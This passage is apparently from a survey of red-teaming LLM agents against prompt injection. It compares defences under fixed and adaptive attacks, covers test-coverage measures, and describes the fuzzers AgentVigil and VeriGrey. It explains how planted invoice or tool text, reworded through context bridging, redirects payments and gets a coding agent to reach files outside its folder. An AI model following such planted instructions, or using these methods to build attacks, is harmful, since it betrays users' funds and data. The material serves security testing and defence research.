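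The search then runs for six rounds. In each round, a language model reads the five best texts so far and their scores, suggests why some did better, and writes one new text. AutoDojo runs the agent on the new text and adds its score to the list. At the end, AutoDojo returns the best of the new texts. The search uses only each text's success rate and has no access to the agent's model weights or to the defence. Fuzzers such as AgentVigil and VeriGrey also revise planted text.

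Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments, which have 389 test cases in total. The results below are for agents that use GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

| Defence | What it does | User tasks completed without an attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Restates the user's request | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
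| Spotlighting | Marks outside data as untrusted | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filters outside data with a classifier | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filters outside data with a classifier | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters outside data with a classifier | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove planted instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
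| Progent | Limits tool calls with a policy based on the request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Checks each action against a plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Runs a program written from the request alone | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that come from outside data | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but AutoDojo got through in 28.0% of cases, or about 109 of the 389. In one banking run, AutoDojo's text contained no sentence that read as an instruction. It looked like ordinary billing information, much like the forged invoice in the first section, so PIGuard let it through unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

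Some ASRs in the table are lower under AutoDojo. With no defence, for example, the ASR fell from 58.6% to 52.4%. This happens because AutoDojo has to return a new text, even if one of its starting texts did better. A real attacker could use the better starting text. AutoDojo's ASR can therefore understate what an attacker could achieve, and a tester should look at the higher of the two figures.

Large differences between defences are more reliable than small ones. Ma and colleagues give no confidence intervals and say they don't treat small differences as findings. PIGuard's change from 0 to about 109 cases is unlikely to be due to chance. DRIFT's ASR more than doubled, but only from 10 cases to 25, and Progent's figures differ by only two cases.

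Attack success also depends on the user's request. Ma and colleagues separated open requests, which leave the choice of action to outside data (such as "do everything on my to-do list"), from fully specified ones, which state the action and all its details. With PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 54.2% of cases with open requests and 17.3% of cases with fully specified ones. The first figure is imprecise because only 24 of the 389 cases have an open request. But an assistant that mostly receives open requests could be much easier to attack than its overall ASR suggests.

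The fixed attack is also a weak test of defences on Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, because it almost never succeeds there. With no defence, the ASR was 0.3%, or one case out of 389, and adding PromptGuard lowered it to 0.0%. A developer who tested PromptGuard only on this model could report a perfect score, even though the same filter left GPT-4o-mini's ASR at 54.2%.

AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against undefended Haiku to only 1.8%, or seven cases. Haiku therefore resisted more than the familiar attack text, at least against a six-round search. This is some evidence of the model's robustness, but almost none about the defences, which had very few attacks left to stop.

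### From a low ASR to a robust defence

Suppose a company adds a filter to its invoice assistant, tests it with AgentDojo's fixed attack and gets an ASR of 1%. It concludes that the filter makes the assistant robust against prompt injection. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The security checks correctly identify the runs in which the attack succeeded.
2. Without the filter, the fixed attack would have succeeded much more often.
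3. The assistant can still do its work with the filter on.
4. An attacker who revises the text would do little better than the fixed attack.

AgentDojo's checks are probably good enough for the first premise if the company cares only about the goals they cover. The faults that Bhagwatkar and colleagues found in AgentDojo were in how it measures utility. A check can still miss partial harm, as one did with the Paris hotel.

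The company can easily test whether the filter is responsible for a low ASR by running the same attack without it. Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR was already 0.3% without the filter, so the filter doesn't explain its low score. The company can also run user tasks with and without the filter to check whether the assistant still works, although AgentDyn shows that easy tasks can fail to reveal the damage a filter does.

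The premise about an attacker who revises the text fails even when the others hold. DataFilter is the clearest example. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate (ASR) under the fixed attack from 58.6% to 12.6%, and the agent completed almost as many user tasks as before. Six rounds of revising the attack text raised the ASR to 33.4%. Running the fixed attack more times would not have revealed this, because every run would have used the same text.

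Changing the fixed attack text is sometimes enough to get past a defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used AgentDojo's Slack tasks to test PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions. AgentDojo's own attack succeeded in 8.0% of cases, and seven other templates, which disguise the attack as trusted data, succeeded in a further 64.0%. The researchers also tested their own filter, which had an attack success rate of 0% on the standard AgentDojo test. After the new templates and ten rounds of revision by an attacker that knew how the filter worked, the rate on the Slack tasks was 30.0%.

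A fixed attack can also hide large differences between defences. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method of training a model to ignore planted instructions with an earlier one, Meta-SecAlign. Under AgentDojo's fixed attack, the two had almost the same ASR, 4.7% for the new method and 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each of them on SEP, a benchmark that tests how models follow instructions in text. This attacker succeeded on 9.0% of examples against the new method and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

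Part of that gap may come from the change of benchmark and from the attacker's ten attempts at each example. But on SEP itself, six fixed attack texts combined succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 28.9% of the time, and a simpler adaptive attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time. An adaptive attack can therefore be weak, and a low ASR under one doesn't show that a better attack would also fail.

The fixed attack is useful for finding weak defences. It takes few resources to run, anyone can repeat it, and a defence with an ASR of 50% has failed regardless of how a stronger attack would do. A low ASR is a reason to run an adaptive test. Running that test for more rounds may raise the ASR further. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's ASR rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve.

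CaMeL and ROPE restrict where the values in a tool call can come from. If the restrictions are correct, rewording the planted text should not help the attacker, so the case for robustness doesn't rest only on the attacks that testers tried. Ma and colleagues make this argument, and some of them also built ROPE. CaMeL's 0% attack success rate under AutoDojo is consistent with this argument, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 26.3% of its user tasks with CaMeL in place.

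## Measuring how much of an agent's behaviour has been tested

A company that has run every AgentDojo case knows how its agent handled those cases, but not which behaviours they left untested. Software testers use coverage to measure how much has been tested, as the share of a defined set of behaviours that a test suite has exercised. Deciding which behaviours belong in that set is the hard part for agents.

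For ordinary programs, test coverage is usually measured against the code. Line coverage is the share of lines that ran during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred during the tests, so covering an `if` statement fully requires tests in which its condition is true and tests in which it is false.

Branch coverage is a weak measure of how thoroughly an agent has been tested, because the same code can run whichever action the model chooses. The invoice assistant's harness runs the same lines whether the assistant pays an attacker or correctly pays Harlow Paper, so a test suite could reach full branch coverage without including an attack.

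*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests measuring patterns of tool use, memory and effects on the environment instead, but reports that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for when a test suite is thorough enough.

### Branches that depend on the model's output

Bugs in the harness can do damage even if the model behaves well. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly the developers of ten open-source agents test their harnesses. The study concentrated on code that depends on the model's output, either because the code uses a value from the model or because such a value decides whether the code runs. In the invoice assistant, the code that reads the amount in a `pay_invoice` call would count, but the code that loads the company's settings would not.

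On average, this code made up 22% of the agents' lines and 32% of their branches. The developers' own tests ran 44% of those lines and 41% of those branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% for Kimi Code, a coding agent.

A test can run a faulty line and still pass. Mutation testing measures how often this happens by making small deliberate changes to the program (a fuzzer's mutations change the input). The mutation score is the share of changed programs that make at least one previously passing test fail. It averaged 34% for the model-dependent code. The tests never reached about 38% of the changes, and they ran another 26% without failing.

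Xiong and colleagues also examined a sample of 700 decisions in this code. The tests had tried every outcome for 26% of them and no outcome for 50%. The share with every outcome tested was higher for decisions about tool calls (38%), perhaps because a tool's definition shows developers what a valid call looks like. It was lower for decisions about recovering from errors (18%) and coordinating the agent's work (14%). These decisions often depend on earlier events in the run, which are harder to recreate in a test.

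To fill these gaps, Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, in which a language model writes tests for uncovered code. The model looks up the data structures the harness uses so that its tests set up realistic situations. One test found a leak in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The harness should remove secrets such as access tokens from its saved history, but it missed any secret in a list inside another list. A benchmark that checks only whether the agent finished its task would probably miss this bug. HarnessTester found 122 bugs in recent releases of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers have confirmed 69 of those 88.

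### Tools, pairs and sequences

A tester can measure the agent's own behaviour by counting what appears in the traces. Suppose the invoice assistant's test suite has two runs. In the first, the assistant pays Harlow Paper by calling `search_email`, `read_attachment`, `look_up_supplier` and `pay_invoice`. In the second, it sends an employee an invoice summary by calling `search_email`, `read_attachment` and `send_email`.

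Tool coverage is the share of available tools that the agent called at least once. The agent called all five tools across the two runs, so tool coverage is 100%.

Transition coverage is the share of ordered pairs of tools in which the agent called the second tool directly after the first. Five tools make 25 ordered pairs, including each tool followed by itself. The two runs contain four of these pairs (search then read, read then look up, look up then pay, and read then send), so transition coverage is only 16%.

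A tester can also treat each full sequence of calls as one behaviour. The suite covers two of the 780 possible sequences of one to four calls. Because the agent can keep calling tools, the number of possible sequences has no natural limit, so a count of distinct sequences makes more sense than a percentage.

Full transition coverage would be a strange goal for this assistant because some transitions may be mistakes. If it calls `pay_invoice` directly after `read_attachment`, it may have paid without checking the account, and two consecutive calls to `pay_invoice` may be a double payment. A tester of ordinary code can often find an input that forces the program down a given branch, but a tester of an agent can only give it an opportunity to make the mistake. If one of these pairs of calls never occurs during testing, the suite may lack a test for it, or the agent may have behaved well.

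Small differences in definition also affect what counts as new behaviour. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which tests personal assistants connected to several services, merges consecutive calls to the same tool before it compares sequences. This keeps a long series of searches from looking new, but it would also hide a payment made twice in a row.

*VISTA* (2026), a toolkit that simulates an agent's users, uses entropy to measure how evenly calls are distributed across tools and across transitions. Entropy is highest when every possibility is equally common. The tool counts in the two invoice runs score 0.96, where 1 is perfectly even. With 99 payments and one summary, tool coverage would still be 100%, but the entropy score would fall to 0.87.

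*CrossEnv* (2026) uses "tool execution coverage" to mean the share of the tools in a reference solution that the agent called. This is a measure of the agent's performance, not of how thorough the tests are.

The counts based on tool names stay the same if the assistant makes the usual four calls but pays an attacker. VeriGrey, a fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, includes each call's arguments in its sequences, so it would count that payment as new behaviour. But nearly every legitimate invoice also has a new amount or account number, so almost every run would count as new.

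### AgentAssay's five-part measure

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, combines five measures of coverage, each between 0 and 1.

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools called ÷ tools available |
| Paths | Distinct paths observed ÷ estimated number of possible paths |
| States | 1 − e^(−*n*/λ), where *n* is the number of distinct states reached and λ is the number expected |
| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried ÷ extreme values listed |
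| Models | Models tested ÷ models the agent is meant to support |

A path is the sequence of actions in a run, along with any tools they call. Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula called Chao1, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If the runs contain *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ appear once and *f*₂ appear twice, the estimated total is

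*d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

Suppose ten runs of the invoice assistant take three paths, which appear seven times, twice and once. The estimate is 3 + 1/2 = 3.5 paths, so path coverage is 86%. If the eleventh run takes a new path, the estimate rises to 4 + 4/2 = 6 and coverage falls to 67%, even though the suite has tested more. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the score can drop like this in small suites. For the two-run suite, the formula is undefined because no path appears twice, which makes it divide by zero.

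The formula estimates what more runs of the same kind would reveal. *StateCraft* (2026) applies it to the states of a simulated file system and warns that the result doesn't establish coverage of all reachable states. Likewise, thousands of runs on harmless invoices may never show the path the assistant takes after reading a malicious one.

The states score depends on the tester's choice of λ, the number of states they expect. If λ is 20 and the suite reaches 20 states, the score is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. If λ were 10, the same traces would score 86%.

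The overall score is the geometric mean of the five parts, which is the fifth root of their product. Bhardwaj chose it so that high scores on some parts can't make up for neglecting another. For example, a suite that includes no extreme values scores zero overall.

### Coverage of a workflow graph

Some systems divide the work among several agents, each with its own tools. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, represent such a system as a graph and measure coverage of four things:

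- agents that the system can reach from its starting point
- allowed tool edges, each linking an agent to a tool it may call
- restricted tool edges, each linking an agent to a tool it must not call
- delegation edges, each linking an agent to another that it can hand work to.

The original invoice assistant has one agent and five allowed tools, so the two runs cover all six items in its graph. Suppose the company splits it into an inbox agent with four tools and a payments agent with the fifth, `pay_invoice`, and explicitly forbids the inbox agent to pay. The graph now has nine items: two agents, five allowed edges, one restricted edge and one delegation edge. The same two runs cover eight of them, missing only the rule that the inbox agent must not pay.

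A run doesn't cover that rule just because the inbox agent makes no payment. Kahani and Bagherzadeh require explicit evidence that the run tested the restriction, such as a recorded refusal or an attempted call.

The evaluation used ten workflows with 403 items to cover. For each tool or delegation edge, a language model wrote a user request meant to make the agent use it, without naming the tool or agent. A program then ran the request and checked the trace. The model had up to five attempts at each one. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, both wrote the requests and ran the agents.

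| Type of edge | Observed in a trace |
|---|---|
| Allowed tool | 45 of 65 (69.2%) |
| Delegation | 31 of 41 (75.6%) |
| Restricted tool | 23 of 248 (9.3%) |

The paper's abstract gives higher figures for the first two rows, 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the totals in the table, added to the 49 agents, come to 403. Each figure comes from a single run. Eleven of the 20 missed tool edges were in one workflow, where many of the listed tools were handoffs that the test harness could not call.

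The restricted row counts violations, because this experiment recorded a restricted edge only when the agent tried to make the forbidden call. Full coverage would therefore mean that the agent had tried every forbidden call. For the other 225 edges, the agent may have refused to make the call, or the request may never have given it a reason to.

Graph coverage also can't show whether an agent used a tool sensibly. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made tools return malformed data, the agent sometimes produced plausible content from it, and the test still passed.

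### States of the environment

Coverage can also describe what the agent changed in its environment. The tester defines a set of possible states and counts how many of them the test runs reach. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) divides each continuous quantity into ranges and treats each combination of ranges as one state.

For the invoice assistant, the tester might distinguish three payment outcomes (no payment, a payment to an account on file and a payment to any other account) and three email outcomes (no email, an email within the company and an email to an outsider). These combine into nine states, and the two runs reach two of them. In a third run, the assistant might make the same four calls as in the correct payment but send the money to an attacker.

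| Measure | First two runs | With the attacker's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 4 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Distinct sequences of tool names | 2 | 2 |
| Distinct sequences with arguments | 2 | 3 |
| Workflow graph, single agent | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Environment states | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The state count goes up because the tester had already separated accounts on file from other accounts. A payment to the wrong Harlow Paper would not raise the count, since both firms with that name are on file.

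A fuzzer can use new states to guide its search. In *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a chess program that contains no language model. Language models read the program's code and chose which variables described its state, mainly the position of the pieces. The fuzzer, ASA-Fuzz, then kept any input that reached a new state.

After two hours, the conventional fuzzer AFL++ had covered about 470 jumps between pieces of code, compared with about 450 for ASA-Fuzz, but ASA-Fuzz had reached 929 times as many board positions. ASA-Fuzz's inputs typically contained about 25 moves that changed the board, compared with about three for AFL++. AFL++ probably gained its extra coverage from code that rejects bad moves.

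The program has a known bug that only a particular series of legal moves can trigger. Yin and colleagues don't report whether either fuzzer triggered it. ASA-Fuzz also had an advantage in the comparison because it searches specifically for board positions.

### Whether higher coverage finds more violations

Bhardwaj claims that a test suite with at least as much coverage as another on all five parts should find at least as many faults on average. The experiment he cites as evidence doesn't test this. It compares models on tokens, cost and response time over 5,250 runs, but doesn't report coverage scores or the number of faults found. In his other experiment, the agents passed every test, so the tests found no faults.

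The invoice assistant suggests a counterexample to Bhardwaj's claim. Suppose one suite contains 20 honest requests that lead to many different sequences of calls and include very large and very small payments. Another contains 20 ordinary payment requests, each with an instruction planted in the PDF. The first suite could easily have higher coverage on every part where the two differ, but only the second could show whether planted text can redirect a payment. However, the claim assumes "mild regularity conditions" on how faults are distributed, and these would have to exclude cases like this one.

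Xiong and colleagues' harness data gives the claim some support. Ranking their ten agents by line coverage of model-dependent code gives the same order as ranking them by mutation score, except that Browser Use and the coding agent SWE-agent swap places. Part of this agreement is inevitable, since a test can't catch a fault in code that it never runs. The faults are also artificial, and all of them are in the harness.

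The link looks weaker for real bugs, where similar gains in coverage went with very different numbers of bugs found. Xiong and colleagues collected 250 harness bugs that developers had fixed, and pointed each test generator to the function or class that contained the bug, without saying what was wrong. HarnessTester found 43 of them, a version without its support for realistic set-ups found 15, and the best competing tools found 2. In an earlier experiment on coverage, the reduced version raised line coverage by about 13 points and the strongest competitors by about 14. This comparison is rough, because the tools had different targets in the two experiments and the competitors' coverage figure uses the best tool for each agent.

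*Test vs Mutant* (2026) found a similar mismatch in ordinary unit tests for Java. A test generator that received only coverage as feedback covered slightly more code than a version with the mutation component removed, but detected 34% of the faults, compared with 40%.

Coverage of the written task description may be a more useful measure than code coverage, because it is closer to the tester's purpose. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) estimates how much of the description a test suite covers, and reports that tests guided by this estimate found over 30% more faults than tests guided by code coverage. Those tests checked code that a model had written from the description, so the result may not apply to an agent's actions.

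Researchers have studied this question for longer with ordinary fuzzers. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) found that 14 of 32 papers used code coverage to judge fuzzers, and recommended counting bugs directly because coverage might correlate only weakly with bugs found. It also showed that coverage can be misleading when used to tell bugs apart. In one test, 57,142 crashes had different coverage profiles, but nine fixes dealt with all of them. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) measured the correlation between line coverage and the number of distinct bugs, and most of the correlations were below 0.60.

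In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours and found a very strong correlation between coverage and bugs found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with ranking them by bugs found. Both results can hold because large gaps between good and bad fuzzers can produce a strong correlation, while a ranking also depends on small gaps between the good ones. Rankings after one hour also did not agree strongly with those after 23 hours.

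*SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, repeats advice to report both coverage and real bugs, and to avoid measures specific to one fuzzer. This advice is harder to follow when testing agents, because all the coverage measures are new and none is established.

None of these works compares test suites for the same agent on both coverage and violations found. Such a comparison would need to give every suite the same number of runs, since a larger suite tends to cover more and find more violations. *X-AgentRed* points out that counting the paths each method produces isn't enough to compare them, because one method may have run the agent many more times to find its paths.

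*Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) describes branch coverage as necessary but not sufficient for finding bugs in ordinary code, and the same is true of tool coverage. Tests in which the assistant never calls `pay_invoice` can't reveal that it pays the wrong account, and tests in which it calls all five tools may still miss that error.

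## Fuzzing the untrusted text that an agent reads

If an assistant ignores one malicious invoice, the company testing it still knows very little about whether another could redirect a payment. A fuzzer automates repeated attempts. Most attempts fail, so the result depends heavily on which failed texts the fuzzer develops further.

AgentVigil bases that choice only on outcomes. VeriGrey also uses a record of the agent's tool calls, and AutoPI works through a list of known ways to construct injected text.

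### AgentVigil and black-box search

*AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the main weakness of black-box search, which is that if every text fails, the fuzzer has no basis for ranking them and can do no better than change them at random.

AgentVigil begins with a seed corpus of injected texts, collected from published research, online sources and rules of thumb to give its search a better start. Each text is a template with gaps for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal, so AgentVigil can try it on many test cases.

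In each round, AgentVigil picks a text from the corpus and has a small language model change it. The changes are deliberately simple. The model shortens the text, lengthens it, rephrases it, combines it with another or writes a new one in a similar style. AgentVigil then runs the new text on a sample of test cases, scores it and adds it to the corpus.

The score rewards a text for succeeding often, and also for succeeding where no earlier text did:

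score = (successes + *C* × new successes) / test cases tried,

where *C* is a weight that the tester sets. Suppose *C* is 0.5 and AgentVigil tries each text on 20 test cases. A text that succeeds in six of them, two for the first time, scores (6 + 1) / 20 = 0.35. A text that succeeds in seven but breaks nothing new also scores 0.35.

If AgentVigil always changed the text with the highest score, it would neglect the rest. It therefore keeps a tree of which text came from which, and picks the text with the highest value of

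score + *c* √(ln(*N* + 1) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of texts descended from this one, *N* is the sum of those numbers over the whole corpus, and *c* is another weight. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) Suppose *c* is 0.2 and *N* is 30. A text that scores 0.50 and has 20 descendants gets 0.58, while a text that scores 0.35 and has two gets 0.61. AgentVigil picks the lower-scoring text because it has hardly explored it yet. The rule comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method of deciding which branch of a tree to explore next.

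### How much the search added

Wang and colleagues ran AgentVigil on 142 AgentDojo test cases, against an agent that used OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model. AgentDojo's handcrafted texts succeeded in 38% of the cases. After ten rounds, with three new texts in each, AgentVigil succeeded in 71%.

Most of that gain came from better starting texts. The seed corpus alone succeeded in 63% of cases, which accounts for 25 of the 33 points, and fuzzing added the other eight. Fuzzing added more on VWA-adv, a benchmark for agents that use websites, where the handcrafted texts succeeded in 36% of cases, the seed corpus in 54% and the full search in 70%. The search on VWA-adv generated ten new texts in each round instead of three.

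Wang and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what it contributes. When they replaced the corpus with AgentDojo's handcrafted texts, progress stopped after about four rounds. When they picked texts at random, ignoring the scores and the tree, progress was much slower. They report these results only as curves, and the random version removes both the scoring and the selection rule, so how much each contributes is unknown.

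They also tried the five highest-scoring texts on 173 other AgentDojo cases and on other models. In the table, a case is a success if at least one of the five texts worked.

| Model that runs the agent | Handcrafted texts | AgentVigil's texts |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The texts worked on new tasks, but on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet they did worse than the handcrafted ones. AgentVigil might still succeed against those models, because its search ran only against o3-mini, and a search against Claude might have kept quite different texts.

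The tests of defences have the same limitation, because Wang and colleagues used AgentVigil to develop texts against an undefended agent and then replayed them with each defence in place. AgentVigil's texts succeeded in 25% of cases against a classifier that looks for injections, compared with 13% for the handcrafted texts. When the harness repeated the user's request after every tool call, AgentVigil's texts succeeded in 12% of cases and the handcrafted ones in 21%.

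The 38% baseline also applies to only one version of o3-mini. On a later version, Wang and colleagues report both 47% and 50% for the handcrafted texts, while AgentVigil stayed at 72% or 73%. Its lead fell from 33 points to between 22 and 26.

### VeriGrey's greybox loop

A failed attack can still be informative. Suppose the attacker wants the invoice assistant to email the supplier list to an outsider. With one planted text, the assistant pays the invoice as usual. With another, it looks up every supplier and then stops. A black-box fuzzer treats these as the same failure, although the second text got the assistant to carry out part of the attack.

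VeriGrey, the greybox fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, uses the sequence of tool calls to tell such failures apart. It works on one user task at a time:

1. VeriGrey writes one starting text for each injection task from a standard template, runs the agent on each text and stores the sequence of tool calls.
2. It picks a stored text and decides how many changed copies to make.
3. A language model rewrites the text. The model receives the attacker's goal, the user's request, the old text and the tool calls that followed it.
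4. VeriGrey runs the agent on the new text. If the agent completes the attacker's task, VeriGrey saves the text as a finding. If the attack fails but produces a new sequence of tool calls, VeriGrey keeps the text as a seed.
5. The loop repeats until the agent has completed every injection task or VeriGrey has used up its runs.

A text's energy is the number of copies the fuzzer makes of it. A text gets one unit if it made the agent call a new tool, one if it produced a new transition between two tools, and one if the whole sequence of tool calls was new. These conditions overlap, since a sequence that contains a new tool must be new, so a text usually gets one unit if only the sequence is new, two if it also contains a new transition, and three if it contains a new tool.

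VeriGrey's rewriting step also differs from AgentVigil's. It prompts the model to write text that makes the attacker's task look like a necessary part of the user's task, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. They argue that models have learned to ignore planted instructions unrelated to the user's request.

### What counts as a new tool call

The energy rule depends on when two tool calls count as the same. VeriGrey's labels include each call's arguments, so if it compares full labels, even a trivial change to an argument makes a call count as new.

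Suppose VeriGrey has stored a single run of the invoice assistant, in which the assistant searched for "Harlow Paper", read the invoice, looked up the supplier and paid. The table gives the energy of the next text under each way of comparing calls.

| What the assistant does next | Energy, names only | Energy, names and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same four calls | 0 | 0 |
| Searches for "Harlow invoice", then makes the same calls as before | 0 | 3 |
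| Makes the same search twice, then continues as before | 2 | 2 |
| Makes the same four calls, then emails a colleague | 3 | 3 |

If the fuzzer counts the arguments of tool calls when it judges novelty, a reworded search gets as much energy as the assistant's first email. An agent's model often words a search slightly differently from one run to the next, even when the planted text has no effect on it. The fuzzer could therefore keep nearly every text, and its measure of novelty would mostly reflect random variation.

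Comparing only names can also hide important differences between calls. Coding agents usually have one tool that runs any command typed at a computer's command line, so reading a file and deleting it would count as the same call. In one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on the coding agent Gemini CLI, only the arguments show the agent's progress toward what the attacker wanted. The agent failed more than once, trying a new command each time until one worked.

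They describe the energy rule in terms of "new tools", which suggests that only tool names count, but their definition of a label includes arguments. They don't report how many texts counted as new, which would show how selective the feedback was. A tester could also group the arguments, for example by recording only whether a payment went to an account on file. A payment to an account not on file would then still count as new, but a reworded search would not.

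### VeriGrey's results on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search, or campaign, for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with up to 100 agent runs per campaign. They did this with both VeriGrey and a black-box fuzzer on each of three models, for a total of 582 campaigns.

They measured the injection task success rate (ITSR), the share of the attacker's tasks that the agent completed at least once during a campaign.

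| Model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 points |

The paper's abstract describes the gain on GPT-4.1 as 33%, but that figure is in percentage points. The relative increase is 88%.

An ITSR is not comparable with an attack success rate, because the fuzzer can try each task many times. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 8.7 injection tasks per campaign, so 100 runs allow about 11 tries at each. If each try independently had a 10% chance of success, the agent would complete about 69% of the attacker's tasks at least once (1 − 0.9¹¹), giving an ITSR of about 69%.

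The gain varies a lot between models, and the experiment can't show why, because the same model rewrote the texts and ran the agent in each campaign. Gemini 2.5 Flash may resist attacks better than GPT-4.1, or it may be worse at writing them. Qwen3 had less room for improvement because the black-box fuzzer already completed every injection task against it in the Slack environment.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the black-box fuzzer themselves, as a simpler tool inspired by AgentVigil, because AgentVigil's code was not public. It starts from a standard template, keeps every new text and changes each one once. It lacks AgentVigil's scoring, tree search and seed corpus, and the seed corpus produced most of AgentVigil's gain. The results show that VeriGrey beats a basic black-box fuzzer, but not how it would do against a good one.

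### Feedback and mutation compared

VeriGrey differs from the black-box fuzzer in its feedback and mutations. Zhang and colleagues removed each in turn, with GPT-4.1 as the model. Together with the main results, these tests cover all four combinations of with and without each.

| | Without feedback from tool calls | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation not tied to the user's task | 37.7% | 44.0% |
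| Mutation tied to the user's task | 59.6% | 70.7% |

Removing the feedback lowers the rate by 11.1 points. Zhang and colleagues report that removing the tie to the user's task lowers it by 25.8 points, although the two rates they give, 70.7% and 44.0%, are 26.7 points apart. By either figure, the way VeriGrey rewrites texts contributes more than twice as much as the greybox feedback. The comparison along the top row is rougher because the 37.7% comes from the separate black-box program.

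Feedback helped most on the attacker's hardest tasks. Without it, the ITSR fell from 43.3% to 21.6% on those tasks and by nine or ten points on easy and medium ones. Hard tasks generally take more steps, so keeping partial progress helps more on them. Rewarding new sequences also tends to favour long ones.

The 11.1 points may reflect more than the choice of seeds. The version without feedback uses no information from tool calls, so the rewriting model may also have had no record of what the agent did after the last attempt. A record of where the attack stalled might help the model write a better text even if the fuzzer picked seeds at random. Testing a version that gives the model the tool calls but keeps every text would separate the two effects.

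Tying the attack to the user's task also assumes that the attacker can guess the task, which AutoDojo doesn't require. The assumption is reasonable for the invoice assistant, since anyone who emails an invoice can expect the user to ask the assistant to pay it. It is less reasonable for a web page that thousands of agents might read for different purposes.

### Four defences

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four defences in place, on a random sample of 31 user tasks with GPT-4.1.

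| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | ITSR, black-box | ITSR, VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Mark tool results as data | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Stop the agent if a classifier detects an injection | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Allow only tools chosen in advance | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

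Repeating the user's request prevents more than half of the successful attacks when tested with the black-box fuzzer, but almost none when tested with VeriGrey. A developer who used only the black-box fuzzer would therefore overestimate this defense. Reminding the agent of the user's task may do little against text that presents the attacker's task as part of it, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

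The tool filter resists attacks much better, and the two fuzzers' results against it differ by only 4.6 points. Rewording the text doesn't help if the agent lacks the tool that the attacker needs. The filter did little harm to ordinary work here, unlike on AgentDyn. The classifier also blocked many attacks, but when there was no attack, it cut the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 85.0% to 50.4%.

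With only 31 campaigns behind each figure, gaps of a few points mean little.

### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Benchmarks use simplified agents, so Zhang and colleagues also tested two agents that people use. The first was Google's Gemini CLI. They asked it to fix a bug and then run a security scan with an outside tool whose output the attacker controlled. They wrote ten injection tasks, five easy and five hard, and allowed up to 50 runs for each group of five.

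VeriGrey achieved nine of the ten goals, and the black-box fuzzer achieved six. Both achieved all the easy ones. The three goals that only VeriGrey achieved involved files outside the folder where Gemini CLI is supposed to work. Many of its tools can't reach those files, but its command-line tool can, so the tests revealed a gap in the harness as well as a weakness in the model.

Ten tasks are too few to establish the size of VeriGrey's advantage. If the two fuzzers were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance of VeriGrey winning on all three goals where their results differed. The black-box fuzzer also failed at one hard goal with no defence but achieved it with the tool filter on, which is more likely to be luck than an effect of the filter. Gemini CLI ran with all actions approved in advance. A user who had to approve each command might have stopped some of the attacks.

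The other study used OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people extend with downloadable skills. Zhang and colleagues took ten skills that security scanners had flagged in its public registry, and wrote a check for the malicious behaviour in each. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills' instructions, running OpenClaw up to 20 times per skill.

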